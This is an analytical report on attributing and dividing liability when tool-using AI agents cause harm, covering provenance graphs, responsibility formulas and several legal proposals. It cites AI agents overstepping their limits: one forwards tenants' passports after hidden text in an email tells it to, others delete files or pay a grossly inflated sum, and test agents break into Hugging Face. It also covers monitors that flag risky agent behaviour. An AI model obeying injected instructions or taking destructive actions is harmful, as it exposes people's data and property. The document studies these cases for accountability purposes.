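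*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why investigators need both a delegation graph, which shows who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which shows where the content behind an action came from. Suppose an email from a stranger contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the tenants' passports, and the agent obeys. The delegation graph may show nothing wrong, because the coordinator had allowed the agent to send email. The provenance graph would show that the instruction came from the stranger.

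Such a graph can show that the manual was in the language model's input, but not whether it affected what the agent did, because the input also contained hundreds of other sentences. An investigator would have to rerun the agent without the manual to find out, probably several times because the output varies. The Operational Agency Graph, a liability proposal that also maps how people and software contributed to a harm, would have the same limitation.

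The overhead is uncertain. The short delay measured for Aegis covers checking and recording one call but not verifying a chain of delegations or storing a dependency graph. Signing records would probably take less work than issuing and revoking keys and getting companies to agree on a common format. A dependency graph may also need to keep copies of everything the agent read, including tenants' documents, which conflicts with the data protection law principle that organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. Storing fingerprints of the documents instead would reduce that risk, but an investigator would then need to get the originals from somewhere else.

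### When one company does not take part

In the example with ten actions, if the letting company and the software firm keep perfect records but the agent's developer keeps none, every chain stops at the tool. Attribution completeness falls to 0 and chain depth to 1, even though the letting company's log still contains every request the coordinator made.

The measures are harsh here, but they reflect a real problem. An investigator could reasonably guess that the coordinator's request at 09:14 led to the deletion at 09:15, but the guess would be much weaker if twenty employees were using the agent that morning. Nian and colleagues regard split records as normal for agents that involve several companies. They list two unsolved problems: how to record a full chain when the companies use different software, and how to reach a joint finding when each company holds only part of the evidence.

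The storage host could refuse any request without a complete chain. That would give the developer a strong reason to take part, but for now it would block much legitimate software. According to Surapani and colleagues, few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards. A more practical rule would require complete chains only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as mass deletions and large payments.

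Another option is to accept the gap and make somebody liable for it. The letting company chose the developer, so it could agree by contract to treat any unexplained action by the agent as its own, and require the developer to compensate it in return. The tenants could then sue the company without proving what happened inside the agent. This would be unfair to a company that had no choice of supplier, and it wouldn't help the tenants if the company had no money.

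### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to go further and calculate each party's responsibility from the records. They start with causal contribution, written κ (kappa). For a party p, it is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if p's relevant decisions had been absent or neutral:

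κ(p) = Pr(harm | actual events) − Pr(harm | events without p's contribution)

Suppose the letting company had a 90% chance of losing its files, given everything that people and software did. If the software firm had labelled the tool accurately, the chance would have been 10%, so the firm's contribution is 0.8. If the agent's developer had built in a check on the size of deletions, the chance would have been 50%, so the developer's contribution is 0.4.

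The next step is to determine whether each party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The standard is what a reasonably informed party in that role should have expected, so nobody can escape responsibility by avoiding information. A party that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm gets a score of zero. The others share responsibility in proportion to their causal contributions, which are two to one in this example. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap.

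The tensor is a three-dimensional table of these scores, with one entry for each combination of party, harm and dimension of responsibility. The paper discusses eight dimensions: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. Whoever deploys the agent gives each dimension a weight, and a party's share of the responsibility is the weighted sum of its scores. If the software firm scored 0.6 for law and 0.2 for standards, weights of 0.5 each would give it 40% of the responsibility. With the same scores, weights of 0.9 for law and 0.1 for standards would give it 56%.

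The formula also does not determine the size of each share. It fixes the ratio between the software firm's share and the developer's, but defines the institutions' share as whatever remains. The two companies could bear 67% and 33% of the responsibility, or 33% and 17% with regulators bearing the other half. Both divisions satisfy the definitions, so somebody has to decide how much to blame the institutions before calculating the companies' shares.

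Hu and colleagues apply the tensor to what they call a concrete agentic incident, a run from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites. Nobody suffered a loss. A monitoring program had learned which patterns of behaviour tend to come shortly before a failure. It flagged a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through the run (risk score 0.51) and a detour to an outside search engine 40% of the way through (0.43).

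The researchers attribute the bad search to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not specifying where it should look, and the detour to the platform operator, for not restricting navigation. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer, for not testing the components together, and almost none to the user, but they do not calculate each party's share.

The monitor's scores could be useful for stopping a run early, but they do not measure κ. A pattern can come before many failures without causing them, as when an agent that is already lost starts searching at random. Concluding from a badly aimed search that the skill's developer should have set limits also requires knowing what the developer had promised or was expected to do. The researchers make this judgment themselves, without evidence from the monitor.

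### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a simpler measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 0 if it did not cause the outcome and 1/(k+1) if it did, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party alone. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the vote was 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

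The measure is helpful when there are more failures than the harm required. Suppose three automatic checks examine a dangerous deletion and all of them miss it. How responsible each check is depends on how many objections would have stopped the call:

| Objections needed to block the call | k for each check | Degree of responsibility of each | κ for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
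| Three | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the second row, correcting one check would not have stopped the deletion, because blocking the call took two objections. If another check had also objected, the first would have become decisive, so k is 1. The last column assumes that the deletion was certain to go ahead unless enough checks objected. It shows a weakness in the formula that Hu and colleagues use. No check made a difference alone, so none gets any responsibility and the institutions get all of it. English courts face the same problem when three companies' agents overload a storage service that any two of them would have crashed. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of those companies a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

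These degrees add up to 3 in the first row and 1.5 in the second, so they can't be used directly as shares of liability. A court could divide each degree by its row's total, but that would give equal shares in every row and discard the difference the measure was designed to show.

### From causal contribution to duty

The PocketOS deletion shows that, in a typical case, neither measure would do much to divide blame among the companies. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could each have prevented the deletion alone, so all four have a degree of responsibility of 1 and would have the same κ. Yet Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard but failed to do the same for the route that agents used. That failure is a much stronger reason to blame Railway than the fact that it could have prevented the loss.

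The result also depends on which possible changes the investigator considers. The letting company's storage host could have refused the deletion too, so a model that includes this option gives the host a degree of 1. If the investigator assumes that hosts obey valid commands, the host does not appear as a cause. Choosing between these models amounts to deciding whether the host had a duty to question the command.

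Chockler and Halpern partly address this with a separate measure of blame, which averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations the party thought possible. Suppose the letting company's manager believed there was a 5% chance that the tool deleted files, and would bear a degree of responsibility of 1 for approving the rule if it did. The manager's blame is then 0.05. An investigator can instead use what the manager ought to have believed. If a competent manager would have put the chance at 30%, the blame rises to 0.3. This is close to how negligence law treats foreseeability, but the 30% comes from a judgment about competent managers, not from the log.

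Hu and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that they leave out duty. They describe κ as "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity", meaning that investigators can use it to decide what evidence to look for. They accept that people must decide questions of foreseeability, authority and obligation. They propose that each party record its obligations and the limits of its control in a "responsibility envelope" before the agent goes into use, and that the parties choose the weights at the same time. People with different values will disagree about the weights, but their disagreement will at least be visible and open to challenge.

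Such a document would have helped at the letting company. If it had stated that the operations manager must have someone test each tool before an allow rule covers it, an investigator would know who was responsible for arranging the test. However, the investigator would learn this mainly from the written obligation, and the calculation would add very little. The parties may also write these documents to suit themselves. A small company, for example, has little power to negotiate with a large vendor. The tenants would have no part in the agreement, so a court would still have to decide whether the obligations the companies had agreed between themselves were enough.

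## Proposals for dividing liability for agents

Logs and formulas can help establish how a harm happened, but someone must still decide who owed the victim a duty. Lawyers and others have proposed several ways to decide this for AI agents. According to Axios, the main dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The proposals also differ on who pays first, who can recover money from whom, and what happens when the records are poor.

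### Modest changes to tort law

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, needs only targeted changes, because agents resemble ordinary products more than most scholars assume. Agents are unpredictable, but courts already handle similar uncertainty in medical cases where nobody knows whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

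In those cases, a court can treat the doctor as having deprived the patient of a chance of recovery, and award the patient's loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor's carelessness caused it. Suppose the letting company's tenants lost $20,000, and there was a 30% chance that more careful training of the model would have prevented the deletion. Under the usual test, the tenants would get nothing from the model developer, because its carelessness probably made no difference. Under a loss-of-chance rule, they would get $6,000. But if the chance was 70%, the tenants would normally recover the full $20,000, and they would get only $14,000 if courts applied the rule in every case.

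Herbosch's other main change would be to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, meaning a flaw introduced while making the product. American law makes manufacturers strictly liable for such defects, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts usually treat an AI system's mistakes as design defects, for which the manufacturer is generally liable only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. Under Herbosch's proposal, victims would still have to show that the data was poor and caused the mistake, which is hard without the developer's training records.

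In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch (2025) gives an economic reason to put most of the responsibility on developers. They are usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, and they can spread the cost among their customers. Users should answer for harm if they understood the risk and went ahead, like a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. Developers therefore need to warn users about their products' limits.

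This reasoning fits a limit on mass deletions, which the agent's developer could build once for every customer. It fits the false label less well, because the software firm could have tested its own tool in a few minutes. In the PocketOS case, the cheapest precaution was probably a delay at Railway, which neither developed nor used the agent. A court should therefore look for the cheapest precaution in each case instead of assuming that the developer could have taken it.

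Developers may object that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Herbosch's approach partly addresses this objection because a customer who understands a warning and ignores it takes on much of the risk. Herbosch also worries that heavy liability could delay products that also benefit people who don't pay for them, and thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk. However, victims would bear that part themselves unless public money compensates them.

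### The Operational Agency Graph

An agent's independence makes it hard to show what the people behind it intended or could foresee. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts look for evidence in the agent itself. They examine three features:

- **Goals:** what the agent's designers built or trained it to pursue is evidence of their intent.
- **Predictions:** if the agent's logs warned of a danger, its developer counts as having known about it.
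- **Safeguards:** the quality of the agent's protections is evidence of whether its developer took reasonable care.

They judge the safeguards by a well-known American formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The formula also works for an approval policy. Suppose 1 in 200 tools labelled "non-destructive" deletes files, and losing the letting company's files would cost $60,000. P × L is then $300, so the company was careless not to test the tool if testing would have cost $100.

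The Operational Agency Graph shows who influenced whom. Its nodes are people, organisations and AI agents, and arrows between them represent influences such as a design choice or a user's instruction. Each arrow is weighted by its legal significance, for example as light, moderate or heavy. An AI agent cannot be liable, so a court follows the arrows back to people and organisations.

One of the five case studies concerns SafeRent, whose software scored rental applicants. Applicants alleged that the scores disproportionately shut out Black and Hispanic people, particularly those with federal housing vouchers. They said the software gave too much weight to credit history and too little to the income that vouchers guarantee. They brought a disparate impact claim, as Mobley did against Workday, but under the Fair Housing Act.

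The first arrow, from SafeRent to the software, represents the design of the scoring model. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the risk of bias was foreseeable and that SafeRent could have used a safer design. As evidence, they cite the settlement, in which SafeRent agreed to withhold its scores for many voucher holders for five years. The settlement is fairly weak evidence of earlier carelessness, because companies often accept restrictions to end a lawsuit.

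The second arrow, from the landlord to the software, represents the landlord's decision to use it. Mukherjee and Chang treat choosing a tool with a foreseeable bias as a separate careless act. Before the settlement, the court refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims against the landlord, holding that landlords cannot "outsource their FHA obligations to a third-party vendor".

The graph is useful here because it separates the vendor's design from the landlord's choice, so a court can find fault with both. It does not determine how much each should pay. Mukherjee and Chang do not grade either arrow as light, moderate or heavy in this case, and two heavy arrows could fit either an equal split or an 80/20 split.

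Two of their other examples are closer to an automated approval policy. In a hypothetical case, a developer lets one agent start others without the user approving each action, a choice they say bears on whether the developer took reasonable care. In a real one, they criticise Chicago for letting police act on gunshot-detection alerts without much independent checking. The city's inspector general had found that only 9.1% of police responses to these alerts produced documented evidence of a gun-related offence, although the vendor disputes the report. Chicago, like the letting company's manager, decided how far people could rely on software it had not built.

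Mukherjee and Chang would find nobody at fault for an agent's behaviour if a reasonable developer could not have predicted it and poor safeguards did not make it possible. The victim would then bear the loss.

### The phantom agent

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose letting courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people and institutions behind the agent. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds either. Gervais and Nay call the agent a phantom because its actions affect people's legal rights but it cannot be responsible for those actions.

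A court would consider how far the agent acted on its own initiative, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. To support the second factor, Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which an agent faced repeated failures, and found no case in which it drifted from its goal.

These factors would help most where a claim depends on intent, as in a civil suit over an agent that broke into someone's computers. They would add little to the tenants' case, which concerns careless human decisions. For crimes, Gervais and Nay prefer punishing people who knowingly expose others to serious danger, for example by deploying an unsafe system.

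The article divides responsibility by role. Developers shape how the agent behaves, deployers choose the safeguards and who has access, integrators fit the agent into a company's work, and users decide whether to rely on it. An allow rule is one of the deployer's safeguards, so the letting company, as the deployer, would be responsible for it. The article gives no method for calculating each party's share.

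Where carelessness is too hard to prove, Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or a pooled compensation fund. Both would help victims of small deployers that could not pay a judgment. A fund could also pay when nobody knows which company was at fault, but careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless contributions depended on risk. Insurers also find AI risks hard to price. Mukherjee and Chang expect their three features to help, since an insurer could charge less for an agent with better safeguards.

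### No-fault liability for whoever runs the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post written after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, proposes making whoever runs a model liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. If the law required intent, a court would consider whether the AI had it. The post argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm bears full responsibility, because that party then has to reduce the harm and cannot escape blame through paperwork.

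Liability for the clean-up call would depend on where the model ran. If it ran on its developer's servers, the developer would have to pay, even though it knew nothing about the allow rule or the false label. If the letting company had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers, it would have to pay. In the first case, the employer of the people who wrote and approved the rule would pay nothing unless a contract let the developer recover the money.

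The rule works better than rules aimed at developers when the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The developer may be anonymous or in another country, but a victim may still be able to find whoever ran the model. That person might have no money, and commenters pointed out that a business could use a shell company to limit its liability. Compulsory insurance, which one commenter suggested, would reduce this problem if regulators could enforce it.

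Another commenter proposed temporarily banning any model that commits a crime, including open-weight models. But a business could then lose its product because a stranger's unusual prompt had made the same model misbehave.

Extending the rule to criminal law is the weakest part of the proposal. One commenter said that a dog's owner should pay for a victim's stitches, but that it would be absurd to punish the owner for biting the victim. The author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. But as the commenter pointed out, prosecutors rarely charge a company over one act by an ordinary employee.

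Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence for general-purpose models, partly because it better accounts for their benefits to outsiders. A developer that had to pay for every harm but could not charge for every benefit might decide not to release a model that would do more good than harm.

Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction rule to make negligence easier to prove. A victim could take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. The Hugging Face break-in fits the first description, and an agent that deleted a whole shared folder when asked to clear out old photos might fit the second.

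Ramakrishnan would also expand developers' duty of care to cover economic and emotional harm, but only where the model's behaviour closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. Choosing the wrong folder looks more like an ordinary mistake, so tenants who lost only their files might still have no claim against the model developer.

### Chains of agents from different companies

In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume a single agent with a known developer. In practice, an agent may choose other companies' agents while it works and pass parts of the task to them.

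Suppose the letting company's agent asks a second company's agent to find a plumber urgently. The second agent takes "urgently" to mean any price will do and asks a third company's agent to pay. The third agent pays $6,000 for a $300 repair because the request came from an approved partner. Each agent did roughly what its developer designed it to do, and no person chose how their actions would combine.

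Existing legal rules are poorly suited to harm involving several AI agents. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its employees depends on somebody having authorised the work. A court can divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but it needs evidence of what each contributed, and that evidence may not exist if the agents did not log the messages they exchanged.

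Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff between agents. It would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A verifiable identity would connect each agent to its developer. Engineers are working on standards for both, but no law requires companies to use them.

Legislators would also have to choose how to divide the loss. They could let the letting company recover the whole $5,700 overpayment from any developer at fault, or let it recover from each developer only that developer's share. California applies both rules, each to a different kind of loss. Srinivasan's third option is to presume that the developer of the first agent, which coordinates the others, is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

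That presumption seems the most practical option, because the first developer can limit which agents its product uses and is usually the easiest for the customer to identify. It might also lead developers to exclude agents from small companies that could not repay them.

The proposed log does not include the approval policy's decision or version, so an investigator could follow the instruction through all three companies without learning which rule allowed the payment. It also covers only handoffs between agents, so it would not record those involving the letting company's clean-up tool, which was not an agent.

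According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, US Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would require consumer-facing agents to have documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users and to keep records of their actions. The letting company's repair agent would probably fall outside the bill because it works for a business.

### When ignorance is cheaper than knowledge

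The threat of liability can encourage companies to keep fewer records if they have no duty to keep them. If a developer counts as knowing about every danger in its agent's logs, as Mukherjee and Chang propose, it could reduce its exposure by building an agent that logs fewer warnings. Mukherjee and Chang also call on legislatures to require good records for high-risk systems. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse inferences against a defendant that controlled an agent but cannot reconstruct what it did, so a missing log could be as damaging as an incriminating one.

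Companies that deploy agents already have a reason to keep records, which could help them show that they supervised their agents reasonably. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, advise them in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* to preserve evidence of permissions, tests, approval steps and the settings in force when the agent acted. These records would help much less if they showed that the manager had approved an allow rule without asking whether anyone had tested the tool.

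If a company deletes a log, a court can draw an adverse inference that the log was unfavourable, but it can hardly infer the results of a safety experiment that nobody ran. Ramakrishnan's main concern is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because the results could help people sue them. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, so Ramakrishnan calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

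A commenter on the no-fault proposal argued that it would solve this problem, since a company that has to pay regardless of fault gains nothing from avoiding evidence of carelessness. This is partly right, but research might still help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and it could bring bad publicity or new regulation. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules would be enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks before any harm occurs.

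Damages are also a weak deterrent against very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. An inspection beforehand does not depend on the company's ability to pay.

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. In Europe, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability legislation after the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, and a debate about harm that occurs during testing, before a product is on sale.

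Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Harm during testing is one example, and Ramakrishnan lists developers' internal use of models and open-source releases among the areas where product liability is limited.

Another gap arises when developers influence agents that work for someone else. A developer could give a shopping agent hidden instructions to favour stores that share revenue with the developer. According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that the law of agency gives courts no clear basis for imposing some important duties on them. Lee would adapt existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to account for their influence.

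### What the proposals mean for a policy's author

| Proposal | Who pays first | Who can recover from whom | What the victim must prove | Most important records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbosch | Usually the developer, or a user who knew the risk | Existing rules on sharing losses | Carelessness or defective training data, and at least a lost chance of avoiding harm | Training data and warnings |
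| Mukherjee and Chang | Whoever was at fault | Defendants share the loss according to fault | Fault and causation | Design documents, test results and logs |
| Gervais and Nay | The people or companies behind the agent, an insurer or a fund | Not specified | Depends on the claim, with less to prove under insurance or a fund | Logs and software versions |
| No-fault forum post | Whoever runs the model | Not specified, so mainly a matter for contracts | That the model's action caused the harm | Which model acted and who ran it |
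| Srinivasan | Possibly the first agent's developer | Depends on the rule that legislators choose | Each developer's contribution, unless a presumption applies | A log of every handoff and each agent's identity |
| Ramakrishnan | A negligent developer | Existing rules on sharing losses | A serious malfunction or other evidence of carelessness, and causation | What the model did |

None of these proposals treats whoever wrote the approval policy as a separate party. Mukherjee and Chang come closest, because their graph could have one arrow for the engineer who wrote the allow rule and another for the manager who approved it. Gervais and Nay would hold the deployer responsible for its safeguards, and Herbosch would do so if the deployer understood the risk, but neither approach distinguishes the engineer from the manager. Srinivasan, Ramakrishnan and the forum post focus on whoever developed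 or ran the AI.

Srinivasan's proposal depends most on good records. Without them, a court could still apply the presumption against the first agent's developer, but that developer would struggle to prove that another company was responsible. If the design documents and logs were missing, Mukherjee and Chang's graph would also show little, and Herbosch's claim for defective training data would probably fail.

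No-fault liability and Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would depend least on good records, because the victim would mainly need to identify the model and show what it did. But whoever compensated the tenants would still need the tool's registration and the history of the allow rule to recover money from the software firm or the letting company.
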